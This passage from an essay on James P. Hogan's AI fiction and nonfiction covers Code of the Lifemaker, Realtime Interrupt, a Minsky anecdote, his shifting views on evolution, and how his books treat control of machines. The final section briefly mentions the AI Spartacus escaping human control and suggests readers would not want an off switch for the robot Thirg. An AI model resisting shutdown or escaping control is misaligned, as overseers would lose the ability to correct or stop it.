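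Hogan told Grossberg, in an interview posted in 2023, that he wrote the novel "almost as a tongue-in-cheek spoof". The comedy is clear from the opening, where the factory's programs blame one another for the lost files. But he meant its questions about AI seriously, and described its subject as "an intelligence that's not a machine". That is a strange description of robots, but he may have meant that they had stopped being machines in the usual sense, because nobody had made them for a purpose. If so, the novel raises the strong AI question in an unusual form. Many people resist the idea that a programmer could write a mind, but no programmer wrote Thirg's, even though his brain is made of circuits.

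### *Realtime Interrupt* and Marvin Minsky

In *Realtime Interrupt* (1995), a human being lives inside the computer. Joe Corrigan directs the secret Oz Project, which is supposed to create a computerised environment that nobody could tell from reality. He wakes up in a hospital, apparently after the project has failed, and finds that nothing in the world is quite as it should be.

A project like Oz must get false sights, sounds and touches into a person's brain, and it must also fill the simulated world with inhabitants. Hogan's remark about artificial nerve signals suggests that he thought the first possible in principle. Any inhabitants that are programs face a much harder version of the Turing test than the one Turing proposed, because the judge lives among them and sees what they do as well as what they say. A reply that would pass in a five-minute typed conversation might seem very odd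 coming from someone the judge has known for years.

The best evidence of Hogan's contact with Marvin Minsky, the MIT researcher whose remark about defective logic he paraphrases in *Mind Matters*, comes from *Classic James P. Hogan Interview*. Truesdale (1993) reports that Hogan presented his idea for a new kind of virtual reality interface to Minsky, who paced around his living room and exclaimed, "By God, Hogan, this just might work!" Truesdale had promised not to reveal the idea.

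The story suggests that Hogan knew Minsky well enough to try out ideas on him several years before the survey. But it may exaggerate, because Truesdale heard it from Hogan while they drank most of a bottle of whiskey, and he had promised to make them both sound brilliant. Even if Minsky used those exact words, he was praising a way of connecting a brain to a computer, not a theory of machine minds. Hogan could have taken the remark about defective logic from a conversation or from Minsky's published work.

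Hogan had also written about AI outside his novels before *Mind Matters*. Baen Books advertises his 1988 collection, *Minds, Machines & Evolution*, as including his thoughts on the subject alongside stories and autobiography. The collection also reprints the opening of *Code of the Lifemaker*. In the preface to the 1999 reissue, Hogan explains that he left the old material as it was and added afterwords where he had something new to say. He wrote that opinions that had not changed at all in eight years would be a sign of having learned little.

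### Hogan's changing view of evolution

Hogan's opinions on evolution changed a great deal. "I'm a great believer in evolution," he told Truesdale in 1993. He described it as a universal process that begins with the Big Bang and continues through chemistry and biology to human societies, where companies, religions and nations compete to survive. At each stage, he said, new laws appear that nobody could have predicted from the stage before. On this view, there is no obvious reason for evolution to stop at biological minds.

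He also said that nature had been trying to stop evolution for fifteen billion years, since living things have ways of correcting errors in their genes and keeping a species stable. In *Code of the Lifemaker*, published ten years earlier, the alien engineers likewise supply repair robots and fault-finding programs to keep every factory the same, and evolution starts when these measures fail.

Hogan later turned against the standard theory of evolution. In *Kicking the Sacred Cow* (2004), a book of attacks on accepted science, he questioned whether natural selection acting on random changes could account for living things. The book did not weaken the overwhelming evidence for evolution, but his doubts do affect how consistent his ideas about machines are.

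Hogan's later doubts about Darwinism matter least for genetic programming, because anyone can run such a program and watch the errors shrink. A person could reject Darwin's account of life on Earth and still accept the self-growing BRAIN that Hogan imagines in *Mind Matters*, since engineers would choose what to select for. The Titan robots are harder to reconcile with those doubts. They start with working sensors and software that the aliens designed, but no designer guides their evolution from there into beings capable of philosophy. It is difficult to see how random changes and selection could produce Thirg's brain if they could not produce an animal's.

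*Mind Matters* came out six years before *Kicking the Sacred Cow*, and the BRAIN is much closer to the view Hogan gave Truesdale. However, he may not have held exactly the same opinions in 1998 as in 1993. In a 1995 piece for the Libertarian Futurist Society, he wrote that he told readers who objected to something in his old books that the person who wrote it "doesn't exist any more".

### Control in the novels and the survey

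Hogan also wrote about machines threatened by human control. In *Code of the Lifemaker*, an expedition from Earth plans to exploit Titan and force the robots there to work for it. The robots take the con man Karl Zambendorf for a messenger from their creator, and he gives them a commandment against slavery. The book ends with people and robots as equal partners. Few readers would want Zambendorf's employers to have an off switch for the robot Thirg, even if they wanted a reliable one for Spartacus in *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*.

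It is unclear whether *Mind Matters* takes up either side of this. The publisher says the book covers the social, economic and political implications of AI, which could include the control of intelligent machines but could equally mean jobs, privacy and military spending. Publishers Weekly concentrates on chess, and other reviewers mention subjects including logic, common sense, neural networks and Penrose's objection. None of these is the problem Dyer's team faces, although the pages on common sense come close to Paskoe's problem.

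A book of this length may well discuss control somewhere without a reviewer mentioning it. But control probably isn't a major theme. Hogan created Spartacus, so if his survey of AI had warned at length about machines escaping human control, reviewers could easily have linked it to his fiction. Van Cleave did link the book to one of the novels, but chose the one about the robots of Titan.
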